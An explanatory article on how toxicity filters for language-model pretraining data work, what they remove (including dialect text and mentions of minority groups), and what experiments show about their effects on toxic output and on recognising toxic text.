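# What language models lose when toxic text is filtered from their pretraining data

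## Toxicity filters and the stages of training

Toxicity filtering removes rude, insulting, threatening, obscene or hateful text from the data used to train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of this data comes from the web, which contains a good deal of abuse. Developers hope that a model exposed to less abuse will produce less of it. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on training data, reports that filtering has this effect. It also reports that filtered models get worse at identifying toxic text and at other tasks, and that the filters remove dialects and mentions of minority groups from the data.

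Whether a developer should delete toxic text before training depends partly on what the language model loses, how much less toxic its output becomes, and how well the alternatives work. The developer could instead keep the text and correct the model afterwards, or label or rewrite the text.

### From raw text to a finished model

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large corpus. The procedure is the same for a recipe, a court judgment and a string of insults. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it and has no particular tendency to answer questions or stay polite.

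Researchers measure how well a model predicts a text by its language-model loss, the average error per token. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss: a loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute the loss on any text, so researchers can check whether a model predicts one group's writing worse than another's.

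Post-training shapes a base model's behaviour after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce good answers to a set of prompts, which turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference to keep the new model from changing too much.

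Steering changes a model's behaviour without further training. As a model generates text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for a direction in those numbers that separates toxic from harmless text, and shift the activations away from the toxic side as the model produces each token. Inference-time intervention, one such method, shifts the activations of only selected components of the network.

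A toxicity filter is applied to the corpus before pretraining begins, so a mistaken deletion is expensive to undo. The developer has to pretrain the model again, or supply the missing material at a later stage and hope that the model retains it.

### Kinds of filter and where they came from

*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones et al., 2024) sorts most filters into three groups: those that work by web address, by word list or by classifier. Blocking addresses is the crudest method. The developer drops every page from a list of unwanted sites, whatever the page contains. Meta did this for Llama 3's pretraining data, and the developers of FineWeb, a large public web dataset, did the same. Address blocking can remove a lot of pornography, but it does little about a vicious comment thread on an otherwise respectable site.

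The strictest word-list filters remove a whole document if it contains a single listed word. The filter for ROOTS, the corpus behind the multilingual model BLOOM, was less strict and removed texts with a high ratio of words typical of pornographic spam. Neither rule takes account of meaning. In one collection of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of the word "bitch", all of them about dogs or other animals. Harmless text that a filter marks as toxic is called a false positive.

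A toxicity classifier is a model trained to score text for toxicity. The developer chooses a threshold and removes every document that scores above it, so a lower threshold removes more. The Dolma team used small classifiers with the labels "hate" and "NSFW" to filter its open pretraining dataset. Many researchers have used Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw.

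The word list came into wide use with T5, a model Google released in 2019. Google researchers built its training data, C4, from a snapshot of the public web archive Common Crawl, which they cleaned up partly by removing any page that contained a term from a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene" words. In 2021, DeepMind's Gopher used a filter based on SafeSearch, Google's tool for screening explicit material out of search results. Arnett and colleagues point out that SafeSearch mainly catches pornography, so Gopher's filter was narrower than a general toxicity filter. They also list C4 among Gopher's sources, so T5's word list probably affected some of Gopher's data too.

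The developers of Google's dialogue model LaMDA used purpose-built classifiers, which they called safety discriminators. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), these classifiers scored and filtered 2.5 million turns of dialogue sampled from the pretraining data. That is a much smaller task than cleaning the entire corpus, although short histories of the subject tend to mention LaMDA alongside T5 and Gopher.

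Longpre and colleagues list 17 well-known models up to early 2023 and mark a toxicity filter for only four of them: T5, LaMDA, BLOOM and DeepMind's Chinchilla. Developers who described their filters rarely explained why they chose them or what effect the filters had. Research groups began to test those effects in 2021. Developers of later models have mostly combined some filtering with post-training.

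### One document's way through a classifier

A forum thread about a football match might open with a friendly preview and end, forty posts later, in insults. A crawler saves the page, and a script extracts its plain text. Developers usually run a quality filter, then remove duplicates, and then look for toxicity, so a thread that reaches the toxicity filter has already passed two rounds of selection.

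The developer's script now sends the text to the classifier, which returns a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.62, the script keeps the thread with a threshold of 0.7 but deletes it with a threshold of 0.5. Filters of this kind keep or delete whole documents, so deleting the thread also removes the friendly preview, and the model never trains on any of it. Most cases are clearer. In a worked example from the data-tool project OpenDCAI, with a threshold of 0.5, an offensive text scores 0.952 and is removed, while a respectful disagreement scores 0.089 and passes.

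The amount of text a toxicity filter removes therefore depends heavily on its threshold. Longpre and colleagues applied Perspective to a version of C4 that had not gone through the word list. A threshold of 0.95 kept 98% of the data, 0.7 kept 86%, 0.5 kept 76%, and 0.3 kept 61%. They also built an inverse toxicity filter, which removes the *least* toxic documents. It cut everything that scored below 0.06, which left 92% of the data and raised the average toxicity. Researchers can use this filter to test how a higher proportion of toxic text affects a model.

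Jigsaw advises machine-learning researchers who filter data to use a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95, because low thresholds increase the potential for bias, according to ModsysML's *Google*, a third-party page of notes from Perspective's documentation. Several of the experiment's settings were therefore much stricter than Jigsaw recommended for this purpose, although Longpre and colleagues cite the same documentation for a general range of 0.3 to 0.9.

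Long documents pose another problem. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit absent from its published documentation, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service. If a developer submits the football thread in one piece, the score depends only on the preview, and the insults get through. A thread with one rude post followed by thirty-nine helpful ones would be removed entirely. Splitting a document into short passages avoids the problem, but the developer then needs a rule for combining the scores.

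### What a Perspective score means

Perspective began in 2017 as a tool for comment moderators, and its definition of toxicity comes from that setting. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also scores insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and sexually explicit language separately, but most researchers use only the general toxicity score.

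The training data were also comments. According to ModsysML, there were millions of them, from forums such as Wikipedia and The New York Times. Between three and ten paid raters judged each comment, and the label was the share who called it toxic, so a comment that six of ten raters called toxic was labelled 0.6. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger successor. Jigsaw and Google first pretrained it on web text and about 4.6 billion messages and comments, then trained it on 38 million human-labelled records from the service's live traffic, most of them in English. Pretraining corpora are full of documents very unlike this data, such as novels, medical pages and court transcripts.

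Jigsaw describes the score as a probability. Its documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, gives the example of an insult with a score of 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute that reading. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, and no real corpus has that balance. If 0.8 is the right probability when half of all texts are toxic, Bayes' rule gives only about 0.17 for the same evidence when one text in twenty is toxic. The score still ranks texts from milder to harsher, which is enough for a filter, but a threshold of 0.8 does not guarantee that four in five of the deleted documents are toxic.

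It is also unclear how often there is one right answer to whether a text is toxic. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this and use "toxic" only to mean that a document triggers the classifier, whether or not a human reader would call it toxic. The word needs to be read the same way in most experiments on filtering.

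Jigsaw also retrained the model over time without assigning version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when another team later rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing language models, 49% fewer prompts scored above the toxicity threshold. A cut-off of 0.7 may therefore have removed different documents in one year than it did two years later.

Perspective was still running as of October 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day, and Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that had used Perspective to filter training data. They have published scores for 5.9 million text snippets so that others can keep studying the classifier, but nobody will be able to run the same filter on a new corpus once the service closes.

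### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

Claims that filtering makes a model "less toxic" or "worse with toxic language" could mean several things, which researchers test in different ways.

| Ability | What it means | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic generation | The model's tendency to write toxic text itself | They let the model continue a set of openings and score the results with a classifier |
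| Recognition (also "toxicity identification" or "detection") | Its ability to classify a given text as toxic or not | They compare its verdicts with the labels in a test set |
| Coverage | How well it predicts and continues text in a group's dialect or about that group | They measure language-model loss on such text |
| Response to correction | How far post-training or steering reduces toxic generation, and what else changes | They apply the same correction to models with different pretraining data |

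A model may rarely produce insults and still predict African-American English badly, because the filter removed much of what its speakers had written. A base model that swears freely may stop after a little post-training, and its earlier behaviour then matters little to people who use the finished product. Many researchers also use Perspective both to filter the corpus and to grade the output, as Longpre and colleagues did, so their tests of toxic generation miss the same kinds of abuse that the filter missed.

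Recognizing toxic text is the ability that a developer is most likely to want without toxic generation, for uses such as content moderation. A newspaper with open comment sections receives far more posts than its staff can check. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* credits Perspective with allowing The New York Times to triple the number of articles open to comments. Moderation software has to detect slurs, threats and veiled contempt, including forms that a polite person would never use, but it never has to write them.

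Companies now build moderation tools out of language models. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma take a written policy as part of their input and check whether a text breaks it. The developer of such a tool starts from a pretrained model, so the tool begins with whatever that model learned about abuse. If a filter had removed most of the abuse from the corpus, the developer would have to use labelled examples to teach the tool what a less filtered model might have learned in pretraining.

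## What the filters remove, and whose text it is

Most toxicity filters were first built for other purposes. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that C4's word list originally kept rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Schools use UT1, a collection of web address lists, to control which sites pupils can open, and corpus builders have used its list of adult sites. Jigsaw built Perspective for comment moderators.

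A false positive does little harm in those settings. If a search engine doesn't suggest a word, the user can still type it, and a moderator can read a flagged comment and publish it anyway. But nobody reads the millions of documents that a pretraining filter deletes, so nobody restores the ones it deleted by mistake.

Corpus builders who used UT1 have handled its errors in opposite ways. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) points out that UT1's adult list, which has about 3.7 million entries, includes sites where users write the content, among them several social networks. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, kept the listed sites, mainly because of false positives, and left the decision to its users. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) aimed to catch as much harmful text as possible, and acknowledges that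 its block list therefore includes many harmless sites.

### Why filters flag harmless text

C4's filter deletes any page that contains even one word from its list. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, so the filter removes a clinic's advice on safe sex along with pornography. A judgment in a harassment case may have to quote the slur that the case is about, and a survivor's account of abuse is hard to write without any of the listed words. The rule makes no exception for pages of testimony, though it is unclear how many of them the filters delete.

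Reclaimed slurs cause a different problem, because their meaning depends on who is speaking. The list contains a form of the n-word that many Black speakers use among themselves. Dodge and colleagues cite research showing that people find it less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. A word list doesn't account for the speaker, and a classifier that sees only the text can at best infer who the speaker is.

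A classifier weighs all the words together, which avoids some of these errors. Longpre and colleagues describe the classifier Perspective as far more accurate than rule-based filters, although it still labels some neutral text as toxic. Many such mistakes come from the classifier's training data. If most training comments containing the word "gay" are insults, the classifier learns to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity.

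The simplest kind of classifier gives each word a weight, adds the weights up to a total z, and turns the total into a score of 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentence about a neighbour who lent someone a ladder has a total of −0.5, for a score of 0.38. If "gay" has a weight of 1.5, adding it to describe the neighbour raises the total to 1.0 and the score to 0.73, so a filter with a threshold of 0.7 would delete the sentence. Larger neural networks take the surrounding words into account, so a single word usually matters less, but they learn from the same kind of examples.

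Dialect can have the same effect. Raters who do not speak African American English may mistake friendly banter for rudeness, and the classifier then learns to treat the dialect's spellings and grammar as signs of toxicity. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators by translating prompts from standard American English into other dialects without changing their meaning. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate for Indian English was close to that for standard English, and the rate for Jamaican English was lower, at about 8%.

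The filters also erred in different directions. One filter missed more of the toxic prompts when they were in dialect. None of these filters was designed for pretraining data, and a translated prompt may differ from what a speaker of the dialect would write. But using translated prompts does rule out the innocent explanation that the gap arises because people write about different subjects in different dialects.

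### What C4's word list removed

Dodge and colleagues compared versions of C4 with and without the word-list filter. The filter cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, removing about one document in thirteen but more than a fifth of the text. The deleted documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, over three times the average for those that remained.

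Dodge and colleagues used an algorithm to sort a random sample of 100,000 deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen of the clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The remaining 69% of documents may also include harmful text, since a page about politics can be hateful. The researchers give no overall figure for harmless documents.

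They also searched the corpus for 22 patterns of words that refer to gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. For each pattern they calculated the pointwise mutual information between a mention and removal:

PMI = log [ p(mention and removed) / (p(mention) × p(removed)) ].

The ratio inside the brackets is the removal rate of documents with the mention divided by the removal rate of all documents. A PMI of zero means the list removes documents with the mention at the average rate, and a positive value means it removes them more often. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest values, much higher than those for race and ethnicity.

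The researchers then read a random sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" and "gay". They judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be non-offensive or non-sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating. These percentages are the closest the audit comes to a false-positive rate. The sample is very small, and the percentages also imply that most of the deleted pages with these words were the kind of text the list was supposed to catch.

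The audit found that the word list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English and 7.2% in a residual category. After filtering, 97.8% of C4's documents were in White-aligned English and 0.07% were in African American English.

These removal rates include documents that really were obscene. They also depend on a statistical model that estimates a document's dialect from its words. The model's developers trained it on 60 million tweets and census data on the places the tweets came from, but Dodge and colleagues applied it to web pages.

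In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers with a background in linguistics read texts from C4 that this model had labelled as African American English. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those to which it gave a probability above 0.9. Many of the remaining texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

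So part of the 42% is probably pages aimed at people searching for rap songs. The figure may also be partly circular. If the model learned from tweets that a reclaimed slur signals African American English, it will assign pages with the slur to that dialect, and the word-list filter will then delete them.

Deas and colleagues found further evidence of the disparity with a separate tool, which detects 17 grammatical features such as the missing verb in "he at home". Filtering with the word list made all 17 rarer. They also tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality. Most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American English, especially in social media posts and song lyrics.

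Toxicity filters are therefore only part of the reason the dialect is so scarce. According to the same dialect model, it accounts for 0.18% of the documents in RedPajama-v2, a web corpus with relatively little filtering, and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages. These corpora differ in more than their filters, but the gap between them is far larger than the drop the word list caused in C4, from 0.11% to 0.07%.

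Keeping more of this text is not clearly better either. Deas and colleagues report that over a quarter of the African American English texts in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to imitate and may reinforce harmful stereotypes. The three annotators agreed little on which texts these were, so a classifier would probably struggle to make the same judgment.

### Seven filters and four groups of people

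C4's word list is old and unusually crude. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared it with newer filters. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that developers had become less open about filtering. They found no mention of a filter for harmful text in the reports on several models, including Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Developers generally showed little interest in side effects, but the Dolma team was a rare exception and had tested its toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

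For the experiment in the second part of their study, Stranisci and Hardmeier drew five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from the August 2024 release of Common Crawl. They identified the people named in these documents and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. This gave them about 128,000 mentions per sample, which they divided into Western men, Western women, post-colonial men and post-colonial women. The post-colonial groups include minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

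They ran seven filters on the text around these names and counted how many mentions each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of hate-speech terms | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier, as used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
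| profanity-check, a classifier used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word lists and classifiers generally removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men, and two of the classifiers removed mentions of Western women at three to four times the rate for Western men. But even C4's word list, which had the largest effect of the five, would only reduce women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. Perspective had almost no effect on any group. The two quality filters removed far more text, and they took more of it from men.

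Occupation accounts for some of the gap. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such material is not necessarily bad, but they are concerned that it changes which women remain in the corpus.

The most frequent matches for the two word lists also suggest many obvious mistakes. C4's list often matched "dick", which is also short for Richard, in sentences the researchers had selected because they named a person. Hatebase's five most frequent matches included "married to" and "slave", a word that any history of the Atlantic slave trade has to use.

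The removal rates are much lower than the 42% that Dodge and colleagues reported, but the two audits counted different things. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the word lists and toxicity classifiers to single sentences, whereas C4's developers deleted whole pages. A biography with one listed word would lose one sentence in the newer experiment but would be removed entirely from C4. The newer study also covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, and it has no data on dialects or on text about communities that does not name anyone.

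The classifiers often flagged different sentences as harmful. Perspective flagged 459, profanity-check 2,155 and the FastText classifier 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective did, but only 36% of those that FastText did. A developer who swaps one classifier for another removes largely different text, even if the amount stays about the same. More recent research, such as *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), audits the guardrails around finished models as well as pretraining filters.

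### Toxicity and text quality

Longpre and colleagues studied C4 and the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, papers and code. Documents with high toxicity scores scored higher for quality than documents with low toxicity, and they were longer, at 2.5 times the average length in C4 and 3.5 times in the Pile. A toxicity filter therefore doesn't necessarily improve the overall quality of a corpus.

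Books are the clearest case of text that is both high-quality and toxic. Of all the sources in the Pile, they had the longest, most readable and most toxic documents, and they also scored well for quality. A published novel has been edited but may still contain violence, sex and profanity.

The quality score mostly measures how much a document resembles edited general prose. It came from a simple classifier that compares a document's words with those in Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, so books were almost bound to score well. Biomedical papers and computer code scored poorly, although few developers would call them bad training data.

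Stranisci and Hardmeier found a similar pattern in how quality filters treat toxic text. Their Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged. The filter based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages recommended by Reddit users, kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Removing low-quality text may therefore make a corpus slightly more toxic.

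Length explains part of the pattern, at least for word lists. If each word has a small chance p of being on the list, a document of n words has a roughly (1 − p)^n chance of surviving the filter. If a listed word appears on average once every 20,000 words, the filter removes about 2% of 400-word web pages and about 99% of 90,000-word novels, even though listed words are equally frequent in both. A classifier is also biased against long documents if the developer splits them into passages and deletes any document with one bad passage.

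A toxicity filter that deletes whole documents can therefore remove a lot of long, well-edited prose, and counting the deleted documents will understate the loss.

### How an accurate filter can remove mostly harmless text

A filter can classify nearly every document correctly and still delete more harmless text than toxic text, because harmless documents are far more common. In an invented example, a corpus has a million documents, of which 20,000 are toxic. The filter catches 90% of the toxic documents. It also wrongly flags 9% of the 10,000 harmless documents in a minority dialect and 3% of all other harmless documents. It therefore removes 18,000 toxic documents and 30,000 harmless ones, including 900 in the dialect.

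| Documents | Number | Share removed | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 20,000 | 90% | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmless, minority dialect | 10,000 | 9% | 900 | 9,100 |
| Harmless, all others | 970,000 | 3% | 29,100 | 940,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 48,000 | 952,000 |

The filter removes 48,000 documents, of which 30,000 (62.5%) are harmless. This share depends heavily on how much of the corpus is toxic. If 10% were toxic and the filter flagged 3% of harmless documents, only 23% of the removed documents would be harmless.

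The overall error rate barely reflects the dialect's losses. The filter wrongly removes 3.06% of harmless text, compared with 3% if it treated the dialect like everything else. A developer who checks only the overall rate will conclude that the filter works as intended, even though it wrongly removes the dialect's harmless text at three times the normal rate. Developers have to measure the error rate for each group separately, but the experience with C4 shows that it is hard to find a reliable way to tell which documents belong to a group.

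Some developers remove a fixed share of the corpus instead of choosing a toxicity threshold. *Apertus* (2025), which introduces an open multilingual model, deleted the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. The share of documents lost is therefore predictable and the same in each language, but the number of mistakes is not. If 2% of the documents in a language are toxic, at least three-fifths of the deleted documents must be harmless, even if the classifier ranks every document perfectly. If 8% are toxic, some toxic documents will remain.

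### What the filters miss

Other researchers have worried more about the toxic text that stays in the data. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, examined 5.8 million web pages from a late-2020 Common Crawl release. Their three methods for detecting hate speech flagged between 4.0% and 6.4% of the pages. A list of sexual terms matched 2.4% of the pages at least once, and 0.7% ten times or more.

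Longpre and colleagues cite this as a study of C4 after filtering, but those rates describe unfiltered Common Crawl pages. Luccioni and Viviano then tested one common quality filter, which uses a language model trained on text such as Wikipedia and favours pages with low perplexity, meaning pages that resemble that text. They divided the pages into three equal groups by perplexity and compared the lowest-perplexity group with the whole sample.

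The filter worked well against pornography. In the third of pages it rated best, only 0.08% contained ten or more sexual terms, about a ninth of the overall rate. The filter did little about hate speech. One detector flagged 3.5% of the best-rated pages, compared with 4.0% overall, and another flagged 5.8%, compared with 5.2%. Racist writing can be fluent and grammatical, so measuring how closely a page resembles Wikipedia will not pick it out.

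The detectors make mistakes, so the exact rates are doubtful. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of harmless pages will give a hate speech rate of about 3% for a corpus that contains none. Luccioni and Viviano knew that their list of hateful terms produced many false positives, and they counted a page only if it had at least three matches. If one match had been enough, the rate would have been 17.8%. Hate speech and pornography also overlap considerably, and another of their detectors flagged many pornographic pages that described violence against particular ethnic groups.

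Since they tested only a quality filter, their results do not show how much hate speech a toxicity filter would leave behind, but there are other reasons to expect a fair amount. Dodge and colleagues point out that people can be hateful or lewd through innuendo, without using any word that belongs on a blocklist. Classifiers also disagree, which suggests that each misses toxic sentences that another would catch, although some of the sentences they disagree on are sure to be false positives.

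A filter can therefore remove a lot of harmless text and still leave a lot of toxic text behind. The filter in the invented example deletes 30,000 harmless documents and leaves 2,000 toxic ones, which make up 0.2% of the remaining documents. At that rate, a corpus the size of C4 would contain about 770,000 toxic documents.

With a given classifier, a developer can reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other. A lower threshold catches more of the 2,000 but also deletes more than the 30,000. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using word lists on web text. Luccioni and Viviano called for better detectors and more careful filtering. To follow both recommendations, a developer would need a classifier that handles context and dialect much better than the ones in these audits.

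## How filtering affects toxic output and the recognition of toxic text

Researchers have to pretrain the same model several times on differently filtered versions of one corpus to learn how filtering affects its behavior, because an audit of the deleted documents cannot show how the finished model will behave. Few groups can afford this. In the main experiment of this kind, first published in 2023, Longpre and colleagues found that stricter filtering made models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognizing it.

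### How the experiment worked

The researchers used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They pretrained it from scratch on each of eight versions of C4 and seven of the Pile. The baseline version of each corpus had no toxicity filter. For six other versions of each, they removed either every document that Perspective scored above a threshold (0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3) or every document with a term from C4's word list. The eighth version of C4 used the inverse filter.

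According to the published settings, all the large models trained for 88,064 steps of 4,096 sequences, with 512 tokens per sequence, or about 185 billion tokens in total. A model with strictly filtered data therefore trained for as long as the baseline, but on fewer documents, which were repeated more often.

The researchers tested toxic generation on the base models, without further training. For recognition, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model for each dataset, using that dataset's labelled examples, for 10,000 steps of 128 examples each. They then tested it on other examples from the same dataset. Every copy was fine-tuned the same way, so any systematic difference in the scores must come from pretraining.

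### Testing recognition

The three recognition datasets define toxicity differently. Social Bias Frames labels whether a text is offensive, including when it implies a stereotype without stating it. ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements about minority groups, some harmless and some subtly hostile. A hostile statement may contain no rude words, as in this invented example: "It's a relief that the new neighbours have jobs, considering where they come from."

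DynaHate is an adversarial dataset in which annotators wrote texts intended to make a classifier fail, such as a hateful sentence without slurs or a friendly sentence full of swearing. Researchers then retrained the classifier on those texts, and the annotators tried again. The project went through four rounds, and Longpre and colleagues used the third and fourth as separate tests. In those rounds, the annotators had to fool a classifier already trained on their earlier attempts.

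The recognition score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

AUC = P(score of toxic text > score of harmless text).

The measure is expressed as a percentage, where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. It reflects how well the model ranks texts, regardless of the threshold a moderator later chooses.

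### Testing toxic generation

RealToxicityPrompts contains toxic and nontoxic sentence openings from web pages. Each model wrote 25 continuations of each opening, and Perspective scored them. The researchers counted a continuation as toxic if it scored at least 0.5, and reported the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation.

A model that writes something toxic in only 2% of its attempts will still do so at least once in 25 attempts for about 40% of openings (1 − 0.98^25). Scores on this test are therefore much higher than the share of toxic text a user would see.

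The researchers also used prompts that mention people's gender, race or religion, taken from the evaluation of Google's PaLM model. Each model wrote 50 continuations per prompt, and the score is the average share that were toxic. These scores are much lower because a single toxic continuation has little effect on the average.

### Results on C4

The table gives the results for C4. The "change" columns show the average percentage change from the unfiltered model across the recognition tests and across the generation tests.

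| Filter | Data kept | Change in recognition | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings | Identity prompts | Change in toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (removes scores below 0.06) | 92.2% | +1.4% | 87.8% | 49.6% | 4.8% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 84.6% | 41.8% | 3.9% | 0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 84.3% | 41.9% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | 81.1% | 40.3% | 3.1% | −9.0% |
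| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | 71.3% | 34.8% | 2.4% | −23.8% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | 65.2% | 30.0% | 1.8% | −35.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | 55.0% | 19.8% | 1.2% | −52.1% |
| Word list | 78.6% | −1.8% | 74.7% | 31.8% | 2.3% | −25.6% |

Filtering clearly reduced toxic output only when it removed a substantial part of the corpus. A threshold of 0.95 had no effect, and a threshold of 0.9 reduced toxic generation by 9%. Even with the strictest filter, the model wrote something toxic in response to 55% of the toxic prompts.

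When C4 was filtered with Perspective, a threshold of 0.5 achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in toxic generation that 0.3 did, with about a third of the loss in recognition of toxic text. Based on these results, a developer who has decided to filter this way has little reason to use a threshold below 0.5.

The word list was a worse choice than the classifier. It kept slightly more of C4 than the classifier did at a threshold of 0.5 and reduced the model's ability to recognize toxic text by the same amount, but it reduced toxic generation by only a quarter. On the Pile, the two filters had very similar effects on the model, but the word list removed 29% of the data and the classifier only 19%.

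### Where the recognition loss comes from

The 5.2% loss at the strictest threshold is an average of four very different results.

| Test | Unfiltered C4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 | Relative change at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 91.2 | 89.8 | 89.4 | −2.0% |
| ToxiGen | 91.1 | 90.5 | 90.2 | −1.0% |
| DynaHate, round 3 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 82.1 | −7.8% |
| DynaHate, round 4 | 84.2 | 81.9 | 75.6 | −10.2% |

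The two DynaHate tests account for about 86% of the total loss. A developer who tested the filtered model only on ToxiGen would find a loss of 1% and might conclude that filtering had done no harm. The average also gives DynaHate twice the weight of each other dataset. Averaging its two rounds first reduces the overall loss from 5.2% to 4.0%.

For texts designed to evade detection, though, the loss is larger than it appears from the percentages. In the fourth round of DynaHate, the unfiltered model ranked a toxic text and a harmless one in the wrong order 15.8% of the time, while the strictly filtered model did so 24.4% of the time, an increase of about half.

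To estimate roughly what this could mean for a moderator, suppose that the scores of toxic and harmless texts follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the moderator sets the threshold to catch 80% of the toxic texts. With an AUC of 84.2, the model would also flag about 28% of the harmless texts, compared with about 44% at an AUC of 75.6. The test texts are much harder to classify than typical comments, so both rates would be lower on a real forum.

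On the Pile, filtering at a threshold of 0.3 reduced recognition by 2.7%, a smaller loss than on C4, although the filter kept almost the same share of the data. The loss was also spread more evenly across the datasets, at about 3 points in each DynaHate round, 2.3 in Social Bias Frames and 0.9 in ToxiGen. At the four milder thresholds, the average losses on the two corpora differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Only the model trained on C4 with a threshold of 0.3 therefore showed the sharp drop.

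That model may have come from an unlucky run, but the filter may also have left more toxic text in the Pile. Filtering at the same threshold reduced toxic generation by 31.1% on the Pile and 52.1% on C4. The Pile's documents are on average 2.4 times as long as C4's, so if the researchers submitted whole documents, Perspective's 501-character limit would have let more abuse through.

### Less toxic text or just less text

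A filter that removes 40% of a corpus removes a lot of ordinary language too, so a model might get worse at recognizing toxic text simply because it has less to learn from. Longpre and colleagues also trained models on the Pile with one type of source removed, which helps test this explanation.

Removing code and mathematics took out 19% of the Pile and improved recognition of toxic text by 0.2%. A toxicity threshold of 0.5 removed about the same share but reduced recognition by 1.6%. The results for quality filters are even harder to explain by the amount of data removed, because the strictest one removed more than half of C4, yet recognition rose by 1.8% and toxic generation by 9.6%.

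The kind of text that a filter removes therefore matters more than the amount, but toxicity may not be the only property of the text that matters. Recognition of toxic text fell by 1.3% when the researchers removed books and by 1.5% when they removed OpenWeb, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Each made up only about 7% of the Pile. Removing the Common Crawl pages, which made up 27%, reduced recognition by 1.9%.

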